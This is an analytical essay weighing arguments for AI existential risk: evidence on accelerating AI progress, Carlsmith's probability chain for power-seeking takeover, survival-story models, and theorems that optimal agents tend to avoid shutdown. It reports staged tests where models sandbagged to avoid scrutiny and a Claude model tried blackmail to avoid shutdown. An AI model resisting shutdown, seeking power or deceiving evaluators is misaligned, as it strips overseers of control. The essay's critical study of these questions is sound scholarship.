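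One plausible candidate for a one-off change is the large-scale reinforcement learning that developers began using in late 2024, which rewards models for solving problems by long chains of reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted straight lines, hyperbolic curves and other shapes to four measures of capability and tested how well each predicted data not used in the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and reasoning models drove it. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that its pseudonymous author has kept up since, notes that OpenAI's models roughly doubled their pace on the ECI in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025. Since each company sped up once, Anthropic's change, which METR attributes mostly to AI assistance, might be the same reasoning breakthrough reaching Anthropic a year later.

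Another data set covers pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model, before any reinforcement learning, predicts text it has not seen. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss of the 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

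The bend in the curve may reflect the end of a delay at OpenAI rather than the start of an explosion. According to a commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem, two years of ordinary human research and a stock of unused compute took effect at nearly the same time. If so, the bend would not be evidence about r. This explanation fits Mowshowitz's (2026) observation in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Mowshowitz also reports, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement.

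Loss is also a poor proxy for I. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly equal pretraining losses but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Most of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, pretraining loss does not capture. Someone who tracked only loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to 2025, and might now mistake a recovery in one part of training for an acceleration of the whole.

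Better data could still narrow the range for r considerably. Since r describes progress with outside inputs held fixed, the most useful figures would separate AI's contribution from the growth in staff and chips. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency grows, how their research spending is divided among people, experiments and running AI researchers, and what share of technical advances AI produces. A company could also give AI agents a fixed stock of chips and record whether the improvement from each generation to the next grows or shrinks.

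Even a precise measurement would give r only at the level of capability where it was taken, and the argument for superintelligence depends on r staying high over a range that no system has yet covered. A 1960 population forecast shows how this kind of extrapolation can fail. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to past world population, which had been growing faster as it got larger, and calculated that the population would become infinite in 2026. The curve fitted the past well, but people in richer countries began to have fewer children, so a larger and more productive population no longer grew faster. There are now a little over eight billion people.

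## Probabilities assigned to the steps of an AI catastrophe argument

Growth equations can at most show how capable AI systems might become. An existential catastrophe would require several further steps, none of them certain. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) lists such steps as premises, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to estimate how likely AI systems are to permanently take power from humanity by 2070. His argument does not need an intelligence explosion, and he tries to avoid assuming that AI systems maximize a utility function, so rejecting those two ideas is not enough to refute it.

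### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, meaning AI systems that are advanced, planning and strategically aware. Such systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, political strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they understand reasonably well what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

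| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 21% |
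| 4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in this way and do more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage. | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5% and would add a point or two for scenarios that do not quite fit the premises.

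Every probability after the first is conditional on all the earlier premises being true, because the chance that two things both happen equals the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. For the fifth premise, Carlsmith estimates a 40% chance that humanity loses power altogether if AI systems have already done a trillion dollars' worth of damage by seeking power. Multiplying his first five probabilities gives only about a 5% chance that humanity loses power by this route. Using 5% instead of 40% for the fifth premise would count the doubts about the first four premises twice and give a total risk of 0.7%.

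Carlsmith gives reasons for his numbers but does not calculate them from data. He allows a 20% chance that the second premise is false because collections of specialized systems might do most of the work people want done. He gives the third premise only 40%, partly because he expects ordinary testing to reveal many dangerous tendencies before release, and partly because companies that ignored them would face lawsuits and regulation. He gives the fourth 65% because, if such systems did look attractive, he expects the less responsible developers to use them and the others to feel pressure to follow. The fifth premise requires much more than a trillion dollars of damage, which is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina but still very far from the end of human control.

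Because these probabilities are multiplied together, small disagreements about them can change the total a lot. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points increases the total from 5% to 12%, and lowering each by the same amount reduces it to 2%. Carlsmith's low and high guesses gave totals between about 1% and 40%, and he admits that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

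In May 2022, he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note gives only the new total, so readers cannot tell which premises he had changed his mind about. He may have become more confident in the first two. If both are certain and the other four probabilities stay the same, the total is just under 10%. So anyone who thinks AI progress since 2021 has all but settled those two premises should roughly double his original estimate.

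### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, approach the problem from the other side. They begin with a two-premise argument, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity, and then ask how humanity might survive. They find four main ways:

- **Technical plateau:** the science proves too hard, and nobody manages to build extremely powerful AI.
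- **Cultural plateau:** a worldwide ban stops the research that would lead to it.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

The three philosophers compare these survival stories to four weighted coins. Humanity tosses them one at a time and survives as soon as one lands heads, so destruction requires four tails in a row. The probability of destruction, often written P(doom), is therefore the chance that the first story fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on.

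If each of the four stories fails with probability 0.6, the probability that all four fail is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13%. This rises to about 66% if each fails with probability 0.9, and falls to 6.25% at 0.5 and 0.01% at 0.1.

Cappelen and his co-authors consider that last figure much too optimistic, because each story faces a serious challenge. A technical plateau is doubtful because talent and money are pouring into AI research. A ban would have to hold worldwide, although every country could gain by breaking it. AI systems might compete with people for resources, and so have goals that conflict with ours. Oversight would have to be nearly perfect because small risks accumulate, especially over the argument's time frame of a few thousand years. If the risk of destruction were 0.1% a year, humanity would have only about a 14% chance of lasting 2,000 years.

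"AI Survival Stories" concludes that P(doom), the probability that AI destroys humanity, is at least 5%. Suppose you are 80% confident that AI progress will plateau, either because of technical barriers or because humanity bans further research. To keep P(doom) below 5%, you would have to be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight would work if there were no plateau, because 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The calculation is useful because it shows what optimists have to believe, but it does not show that the belief is unreasonable, and many optimists would readily accept it.

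How large a disagreement looks also depends on which outcome one measures. If one person gives each story a 90% chance of success and another gives each 10%, their probabilities of destruction differ by a factor of 6,561. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly apply this factor to the probabilities of survival, which differ by a factor of only about three.

Carlsmith's 5% and the 6.25% are probabilities of different outcomes over different periods. Carlsmith's figure covers the period up to 2070, and the other covers millennia. Cappelen and his co-authors count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to direct their own lives, but they exclude a future in which AI systems merely hold political control, which might well count as a loss of power under Carlsmith's definition.

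### How the choice of steps moves the answer

Someone who knows nothing about AI and therefore gives every step a probability of 50% would get a 25% risk of catastrophe from the two-premise argument, 6.25% from the four survival stories, and 1.6% from Carlsmith's six premises. The person's knowledge is the same in all three cases, so the estimates differ only because the arguments have different numbers of steps.

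So 50% is not neutral. To keep the 25% estimate while using the survival stories, the person would have to assign each story a 71% chance of failing. The arithmetic doesn't settle whether they should make that adjustment or give up the 25%.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, finds the same instability within the four-story model. He starts with 50% for each story, which gives a 6.25% risk of destruction. He then observes that people may well use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, which won't work if alignment has failed, because the overseers must be aligned too. If this kind of oversight made up half of oversight's chance of success, that chance falls from 50% to 25%, and the risk rises to 9.4%. Grossi next splits oversight into three kinds, which rely on alignment, on a ban, or on neither. Only the last is still possible once alignment and the ban have failed, and the risk becomes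 10.4%.

Cappelen and his co-authors could reply that they had already supposed that the earlier stories had failed when they assigned 50% to oversight, so there was no reason to lower it again. Grossi's calculation works only if the 50% was estimated without that supposition. He also concedes that the rule he relies on, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities one has no grounds to distinguish, is controversial.

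The risk can also fall. Adding a fifth category for survival stories that nobody has thought of, with a 50% chance of success, lowers the risk to 3.1%. If that category turns out to contain four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, the risk is 0.39%. Grossi infers that no particular number or range for P(doom) has a sensible basis, and that one can state it only relative to an assumption about the unknown stories.

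That objection goes too far if someone has actual reasons for their inputs. But it is a strong objection to filling in 50% wherever one has no idea, and any estimate with several round numbers near the middle of the scale is suspect.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Critics who find Carlsmith's estimate too low often accuse him of what Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone commits this fallacy by breaking a claim into many steps, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying the probabilities until the claim looks unlikely. Even if each of ten steps is 90% likely, the product is only about 35%.

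Carlsmith discusses three ways that dividing his argument into premises could make his estimate too low. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so the conditional probabilities they assign to later ones stay too low. They may be reluctant to call anything 99% likely, so every extra premise lowers the total whether or not it adds real doubt. The conclusion can also be true even if one of the premises is false. For example, researchers might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives that his second premise describes. Carlsmith accepts this third point and treats his estimate as a lower bound.

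Readers can also miss how much confidence a low total implies. A commenter on the forum discussion *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* pointed out that estimating a 5% risk means being about 95% sure that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed to them "an awful lot of confidence".

In the same discussion, Carlsmith replied that leaving a claim whole is also risky, because it can hide how many separate things have to happen. He also tried a three-premise version: 65% that APS systems will be possible, 35% that safe ones will be much harder to build, and 20% that the unsafe ones will then cause an existential catastrophe. The product is again about 5%. Carlsmith did not think the exercise did all that much, and it is weak evidence against a bias because he was already used to the six-premise version and deliberately kept his probabilities consistent.

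In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland suspects that Carlsmith leads readers to underestimate the risk by asking how humanity could fall into catastrophe. Lifland would rather ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. He compares his objection to a complaint by Nate Soares of MIRI that the risk may be disjunctive, meaning that any one of several failures would be enough to cause catastrophe.

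The probability of catastrophe can look higher when the argument lists the steps needed to avoid it. Suppose five things have to go right, and each is 80% likely given that the earlier ones have. The chance that they all go right is about 33%, which leaves a 67% chance of failure. An optimist could object that this argument also commits the multiple-stage fallacy, because splitting success into many steps can make it look too unlikely.

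Neither accusation is decisive by itself. Some outcomes do require many steps, as Carlsmith says, and in those cases a small product of the probabilities is correct. A critic who thinks the method made Carlsmith's estimate too low still has to say which of the six probabilities is too low, and why.

### Stories that nobody has thought of

*AI Survival Stories* was the target article in a journal exchange. In one reply, *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Leonard Dung argues that its method overestimates the risk. He points out that the calculation is right only if the list of survival stories is complete. He describes a future with many superhuman AI systems, some of them uncontrolled, in which none can take over because the others would stop it, just as no single human has ever been able to conquer the world. The list omits this future, in which AI progress has not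 plateaued, the systems need not be aligned, and people are not detecting or disabling dangerous ones.

Dung argues that widening the definition of oversight to include such cases, or adding a category for everything else, would not help. The probabilities people choose depend on which futures they have in mind, and nobody can estimate the chance of a scenario they have never considered. He therefore treats the survival method's estimate as an upper bound on the risk. Arguments like Carlsmith's provide a lower bound, since they leave out other routes to catastrophe, and Dung recommends using both.

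In their response, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their figure is in principle an upper bound, but doubt that it is far too high. They compare their estimate to judging how likely a friend is to come to a party. You list the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter cancelling. There may be other reasons, but it would be strange if the friend stayed away for one not on your list.

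The analogy is not very reassuring, because people know a great deal about why guests miss parties but have no experience of superhuman AI. Dung had also just described a way of surviving that Cappelen and his co-authors were happy to add as a fifth story. Even if that story had only a 20% chance of success, it would lower their 6.25% probability of catastrophe to 5%.

Another advantage of Dung's proposal is that the two bounds can expose an inconsistency. Suppose someone accepts Carlsmith's later estimate of more than 10% by 2070 and also gives each of the four survival stories a 50% chance. Their lower bound is then over 10%, but their upper bound, which covers a much longer period, is only 6.25%. The inconsistency is not exact because the two definitions of catastrophe differ a little, but this person should probably revise at least one of their estimates.

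A chain can leave out connections between its steps as well as whole stories. Grossi suggests that accidents at nuclear plants led to cuts in nuclear research, leaving the world with older, less safe reactors. Similarly, a failed attempt to ban advanced AI could lead to cuts in research on controlling it, making oversight less likely to work than if nobody had tried a ban. A conditional probability can account for this, since it averages over all the ways the ban might have failed. But a government deciding whether to attempt a ban would want to know the effect of the attempt, which the average doesn't show. Neither chain represents the order of events within its time frame, although it matters a great deal whether a reliable alignment method arrives before or after dangerous systems.

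### Carlsmith's argument as a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network is one way to represent such connections. It is a diagram with a node for each uncertain claim and an arrow to each claim from the ones that directly affect it. Each node has a table that gives the claim's probability for every combination of truth values of the claims that directly affect it.

Suppose that competition between AI developers is equally likely to be fierce or mild. If it is fierce, there is a 90% chance that someone deploys dangerous systems and a 60% chance that nobody can then bring them under control. If it is mild, the chances are 40% and 20%. The chance of both failures is therefore 54% under fierce competition and 8% under mild competition, which averages to 31%. Multiplying the average chances of each failure, 65% and 40%, gives only 26%, because it ignores the fact that both failures are more likely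 when competition is fierce. A simple chain also gives 31% if the estimator raises the 40% to 48%, because a deployment is itself evidence of fierce competition. Few people would make that correction accurately in their heads, but the network calculates it automatically.

A network, however, needs many more probabilities. A claim that depends on three yes-or-no questions needs eight where Carlsmith gave one, and there is no additional data for estimating them.

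The MTAIR project included Carlsmith's argument in a larger, hand-built network model of AI risk. Its successor, AMTAIR, uses language models to extract such networks from written arguments. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of a thesis on AMTAIR, presents a six-premise version that it attributes to Carlsmith by way of MTAIR. The first premise is now that transformative AI will arrive this century, with a probability of 80%. The other five have probabilities of 95%, 40%, 65%, 50% and 65%. These are not Carlsmith's numbers, and they multiply to 6.4%, although the chapter gives the total as 5%, as Carlsmith did. The total stayed the same while the premises changed, which suggests that people remember the output of such a model much better than its assumptions.

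*Discussion*, a later chapter of the thesis, reports that when the program failed to distinguish a claim that supported another from one that was merely related to it, the original text was often ambiguous. Standard Bayesian networks do not allow loops, so if an accident leads to regulation, and regulation makes further accidents less likely, the modeller has to represent each period separately or leave the feedback out.

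### Disputes about the inputs

Other critics mostly accept the argument's structure but question its premises. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the case for Carlsmith's third and fourth premises is inadequate. Both premises get support from instrumental convergence, the thesis that some means, such as power, are useful for a wide range of final goals. Thorstad objects that the argument requires an extreme degree of misalignment. An AI system that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, but it would not overthrow anyone. A catastrophe requires systems that care so little about humanity's loss of power, or so much about something else, that they would accept that loss to reach their goals.

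AI systems have learned the wrong goal in many known cases. One agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad replies that many of these systems were very simple, and that language models have a much better grasp of what people want. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, for what Thorstad considers the correct moral reasons.

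A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a capable agent would act. The response by Cappelen and his co-authors lists several tests with contrary results. In some, models pretended to be less capable than they were to avoid scrutiny. In another, a Claude model attempted to blackmail its supervisor to avoid being shut down. Researchers staged these situations, so the tests show that such behaviour can occur, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use or whether it would go as far as Carlsmith's argument requires.

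Thorstad concludes that the existing arguments do not establish the strong claim. But Carlsmith gave the third premise only 40%, so he already thought it more likely false than true. Showing that the premise is unproven does not show that 40% is too high. For that, Thorstad would need his own estimate, and it would have to be quite low to change the total much. Cutting the third premise to 4% would lower the total to about 0.5%.

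In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) argues that Cappelen and his co-authors do not show in *AI Survival Stories* that powerful AI systems would engage in destructive conflict with humanity, since countries often have conflicting goals without annihilating each other. Cappelen and his co-authors reply that countries deter each other because they are roughly comparable in strength, and that people might have no way to deter vastly more powerful AI systems. They add that they never claimed to prove that alignment will fail, and that it is enough if each of their considerations lowers its chance of success by a few percentage points. This is a reasonable defence of a probability estimate, but the considerations do not determine how many points to subtract.

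Two other critics, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, suggest that the most likely route to a ban on AI research is social unrest after rapid automation. Cappelen and his co-authors reply that they know of no good example of labour unrest that led to a permanent ban on automation in a whole field, and that the Luddites failed to stop textile machinery. New Jersey does still forbid drivers to pump their own petrol, under a law inspired by worries about automation. They also point out that angry workers in the United States have little influence over AI policy in China. These points are relevant to the probability of a cultural plateau, though neither side says how much it should change.

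Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, questions what the calculation counts as survival. Humanity might survive for a very long time but live miserably because AI systems had taken most of the resources. Cappelen and his co-authors concede that their definition of existential risk excludes this outcome, but they think extinction is more likely, because competition that pushed people down to subsistence would probably push them below it.

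### What the multiplication achieves

An obvious complaint about all these figures is that they are falsely precise. A number like 5.1% looks like a measurement, but nobody can check these figures against a record of past cases. Grossi makes the point using an old distinction in economics between risk, where the odds are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. Multiplying six guesses together treats uncertainty as if it were risk.

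Carlsmith concedes that his numbers are unstable and that his premises are not precise enough for a prediction market. He still prefers numbers to a phrase like "significant risk", because they communicate his view better and make it easier to disagree with. Two people can both accept that phrase when one means 1% and the other 40%. A government that decides how much to spend on AI safety implicitly assumes some level of risk, even if it refuses to estimate it.

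The numbers are most useful when two people compare them premise by premise. Suppose one person puts the total risk at 5% and another at 0.5%. The totals alone don't show why they disagree. If they differ only on the third premise, they can examine how well developers' tests detect dangerous goals. If they differ on the fifth, the history of how governments respond to accidents is more relevant. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) takes this approach, matching its own claims to Carlsmith's premises one by one.

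Carlsmith shows that if his six probabilities are right, the risk by this route is about 5%. Nobody disputes that, but a conclusion about the real world also requires the premise that the six probabilities are reasonable, which is almost the whole of the original question. Multiplying them adds no evidence, so the fact that the 5% came out of a calculation is no reason to trust it more.

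## Theorems that most reward functions favour power

Carlsmith's case that AI systems will seek power draws heavily on instrumental convergence. If power helps with nearly every goal, developers can't avoid the problem just by choosing a different goal. The best-known attempt to put this idea into mathematics is a set of theorems about how many reward functions make an agent do better by staying switched on and keeping its options open.

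### The informal thesis

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems will tend to protect themselves from harm, protect their utility functions from modification, and acquire resources. For example, a machine that sorts mail and a machine that designs drugs have different goals, but each will achieve less if someone switches it off. He called these three tendencies drives because they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", and he warned that a system with harmless goals may still do harm.

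Bostrom (2012), in *The superintelligent will*, generalised this into the thesis that some things are useful as means "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. In the same paper, he defended the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Together, the two theses suggest that a superintelligent system might have almost any final goal and would probably seek power as a means to it.

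But "a wide range" is vague. It could mean nearly all goals or just many of them, and it isn't obvious how to count goals.

### A world of states and rewards

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to count them in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model the agent's world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. Those probabilities depend only on the present state and action.

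A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the agent collects the reward of every state it visits. A discount rate between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. At a discount rate of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, or 10 in total. A policy is a rule that specifies an action in every state, and an optimal policy yields the largest possible discounted total. Turner and colleagues use optimal policies as a formal stand-in for highly intelligent agents.

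They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To find the power of a state, one works out how well an optimal agent could do from there under each reward function, and takes the average:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here γ is the discount rate, V(s) is the total discounted reward that an optimal agent collects starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward of s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The fraction in front converts the total into an average reward per step.

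Suppose that each state's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state leads only back to itself, so the agent gets that state's reward, which averages 1/2, and the power of shutdown is 1/2. If the agent can instead choose between two states and stay in the one it prefers, it gets the higher of two random rewards, which averages 2/3. With three states the average is 3/4, and with *n* it is *n*/(*n* + 1), so power increases with the number of options, but each extra option adds less than the one before.

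### Counting by swapping rewards

For any action, some reward function makes it optimal. Turner and colleagues therefore ask how many reward functions favour each action. They take a reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. They say that "most" reward functions favour going right over going left if, for every reward function, at least as many of its reassignments favour right as favour left.

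The proofs depend on swapping rewards between states. Suppose that an agent at a fork can go left to a single end state, where it stays for good, or right, where it can choose between two. If an assignment of rewards makes left best, swapping the reward on the left with one of those on the right makes right best. Every assignment that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, so the assignments that favour left cannot be the majority.

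The same trick works in larger worlds if the options on the right contain a copy of the options on the left, which means that one can relabel the states on the left so that everything the agent could do there matches something it could do on the right. This gives two main theorems:

- **More options, more power.** If the options at one state contain a copy of the options at another, it has at least as much power under most reward functions.
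- **Keeping options open tends to be optimal.** If two actions lead into separate regions, and one region contains a copy of the other, then most reward functions favour entering the larger region.

Both theorems hold at every discount rate, but a perfect copy is a strong requirement. Turner and colleagues prove a less demanding version for agents that care only about their average reward in the long run, so only where they end up matters. If such an agent can reach several end states, it tends not to finish in any given one, including shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while the other directions lead to thousands of different outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, even though most of them look nothing like the game's scoring.

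Suppose, for example, that the agent can reach four end states, one of which is shutdown, and that their rewards are 10, 6, 3 and 1 in some order. Shutdown is best, with a reward of 10, in six of the 24 possible orders, and the agent avoids it in the other three quarters. If there were 99 other end states instead of three, shutdown would be best in only one case in a hundred.

Reading these fractions as probabilities requires assuming that every assignment is equally likely. With that assumption, the first fraction means a 75% chance that an agent will avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues accept that some assignments may be more likely than others, and that developers usually try to specify a good reward function. They also write that they have not proved that superintelligent agents would seek power, though someone who knew only the paper's title could easily think they had.

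### Where the conditions fail

In a long discussion on AI safety forums, a critic complained that readers had to get through about twenty definitions to find out which environments the theorems cover, and that they cover fewer than readers would expect.

Randomness can prevent the theorems from applying. Suppose the ghosts in Pac-Man move at random. Running into a ghost leads to one final screen with certainty, but a player who stays alive can't be certain of reaching any particular final screen. The certain outcome has no copy among the uncertain ones, so the theorems don't apply. Most reward functions probably still favour survival in this version, but nobody has proved it by this method. Turner and colleagues briefly mention this difficulty in their paper as a matter for future work.

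Another obstacle arises when the two actions do not lead into separate regions. The critic's example was a car on a one-way street. Suppose the street has five parking places, the last of which counts as shutdown, and the car can either stay where it is or move on by one place. At the first place, staying for good is best only if that place has the highest reward, which is true for one in five ways of assigning the rewards. Most reward functions therefore favour moving on, even though doing so gives up an option and lowers the car's power from 5/6 to 4/5.

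Turner answered that the car still parks before the last place in four fifths of the assignments, so it still tends to avoid shutdown. He was right, but the critic was also right that the paper's title is about seeking power. The paper includes an environment in which the action that leads to more power is optimal for only a third of reward functions. The same overlap between regions occurs wherever an agent can undo its actions, as people often can.

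None of this makes the theorems false, since they only gave sufficient conditions. But it limits how far they support Bostrom's thesis, which was about a wide range of situations. Christian Tarsney makes this point about all such results in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025).

### Agents that are not optimal

No real system follows an optimal policy in a complicated world. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop the assumption of optimality. They return to Pac-Man, simplified to three possible outcomes: the ghost kills him, he eats a cherry, or he eats an apple. The table lists every way of assigning utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes and shows what two very different agents would do in each case.

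| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Agent that picks the highest | Agent that picks the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | ghost | apple |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | ghost | cherry |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry | apple |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry | ghost |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple | cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple | ghost |

The agent that picks the outcome with the highest utility survives in four of the six cases, and so does the agent that picks the lowest. An agent that ignores utilities and chooses at random also survives two thirds of the time. All three tend to survive because two of the three outcomes involve survival. This makes it somewhat harder to read the theorems as expressing Omohundro's idea that agents protect themselves because survival is useful to them.

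These agents are all retargetable, at least in the formal sense. Roughly, for every setting that makes the agent choose death, swapping produces other settings that make it choose something else. If there are *n* such swaps for each setting that leads to death, and they never produce the same setting twice, then at least *n* times as many settings lead to survival as to death. An agent that runs into the ghost whatever its settings is not retargetable, so the result does not cover it.

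Turner and Tadepalli suspect that retargetability grows with ability. Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple. An early learning algorithm, DQN, could not find its way out of the first room, so no choice of rewards could make it go anywhere else. A later one, Go-Explore, explores well enough that different rewards would probably send it to different places. Turner and Tadepalli infer that sufficiently advanced training will, for most settings of the reward function, produce systems that seek power.

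The qualifier "for most settings" limits what one can conclude, because developers don't choose settings at random. Most positions of a steering wheel would take a car off the road, but most cars stay on it because drivers choose the position. Turner and Tadepalli themselves say the result is no cause for concern if the system's goals are in line with human interests.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to bring training into the model. They consider all the goals, or reward functions, under which an agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so an agent that reached it might have learned to go for either the coin or the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

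Suppose the trained agent enters a situation unlike any in its training, where it can shut down or carry on. The rewards of states it has never visited made no difference in training, so swapping them turns one compatible goal into another. If a goal makes shutdown best, swapping the reward for shutdown with that of a state the agent could revisit indefinitely makes carrying on best. With *n* such states, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, which is at least 90% when *n* is nine.

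Krakovna and Kramar state their assumptions explicitly. The agent must learn a goal and care enough about the distant future. The new situation must be one from which it can't reach any state it knows from training. Rewards can't be negative, which matters because an agent that received a negative reward at every further step would have a reason to stop. They also assume that training is equally likely to produce any of the compatible goals.

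The conclusion depends mostly on that last assumption, and CoinRun is evidence against it. An agent with a randomly chosen compatible goal could have gone anywhere once the coin had moved. The actual agent extended a simple pattern from its training to the new levels. That pattern was wrong, which is a real safety problem, but it was hardly random. Whether the patterns that AI systems learn will lead them to resist shutdown depends on how they are trained and how networks generalize, which the count leaves out.

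### Useful, pursued, and pursued to catastrophe

Thorstad's 2026 paper on power-seeking separates three claims that are easy to run together:

1. Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of agents are likely to pursue power.
3. They are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would lose its own power permanently and catastrophically.

Bostrom's statement moves from the first claim to the second, but the argument for existential catastrophe needs the third. Thorstad uses money to illustrate the gaps between the claims. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, and he pursues it in the sense that he hopes to be paid every month. He would not rob a bank even if he were sure to get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Very few people would want to rule the world.

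Thorstad accuses Turner and colleagues of premise shifting, which means supporting a different premise from the one the argument needs. Their theorems are about avoiding shutdown and keeping options open, and they themselves call the further step to taking resources from everyone else a conjecture. Thorstad adds that power in their sense is being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever those are, and an agent might want that in order to save the whales. Keeping one's options open also doesn't clearly require getting rid of people. Dmitri Gallow has argued that getting rid of people could even close off options, since there would be fewer agents left to interact with.

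A defender can reply that avoiding shutdown is more important than Thorstad allows. He treats it as a later step that explains why people could not stop a system already trying to disempower them. But even a system with modest aims is already in conflict with its operators if it won't let anyone switch it off, and the harder they try, the further it may have to go to stop them. This is a plausible story of how the second claim could lead to the third, but it isn't in the model. The model contains no operators, and the agent avoids shutdown just by choosing a different action, which harms no one. The defender needs the further premise that real systems could avoid shutdown only by overpowering people, and would be willing to do so.

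An older theorem seems to come closer to catastrophe. In 2015, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares modelled a universe divided into regions, with an agent that moves resources between them to maximize the sum of its utilities. The agent will strip any region it is indifferent to if it can use the resources better elsewhere, which would be disastrous if humanity lived there. But the modeller has to assume the indifference, and whether AI systems would be indifferent to us is most of what people disagree about.

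### Dreamland

Thorstad next objects that the threat may not be durable, because developers could easily remove it. In the earlier example, the agent had four end states, and shutdown was best in a quarter of the assignments. Suppose developers replace shutdown with nine harmless end states, in each of which the agent only counts a different flock of imaginary sheep, and leave the other three end states unchanged. There are now twelve end states, and one of the harmless nine is best in three quarters of the assignments.

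Thorstad calls such a place Dreamland. His version is a large network of states that the agent can move around freely but never leave. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the theorem about keeping options open implies that most reward functions favour going there.

Turner and colleagues can accept this, in which case developers can make agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. Or they can object that an intelligent agent would see that one flock of sheep is much like another, and would value all these states about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy for that reply but thinks it abandons the method, because if the states of Dreamland shouldn't be counted separately, there is no clear reason to count the alternatives to shutdown separately.

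The first reply also creates a problem for developers. An agent that found Dreamland more attractive than its work would go there at once, so nobody could sell such an agent. Any developer would train this tendency away, and Dreamland would then stop working as a safety measure.

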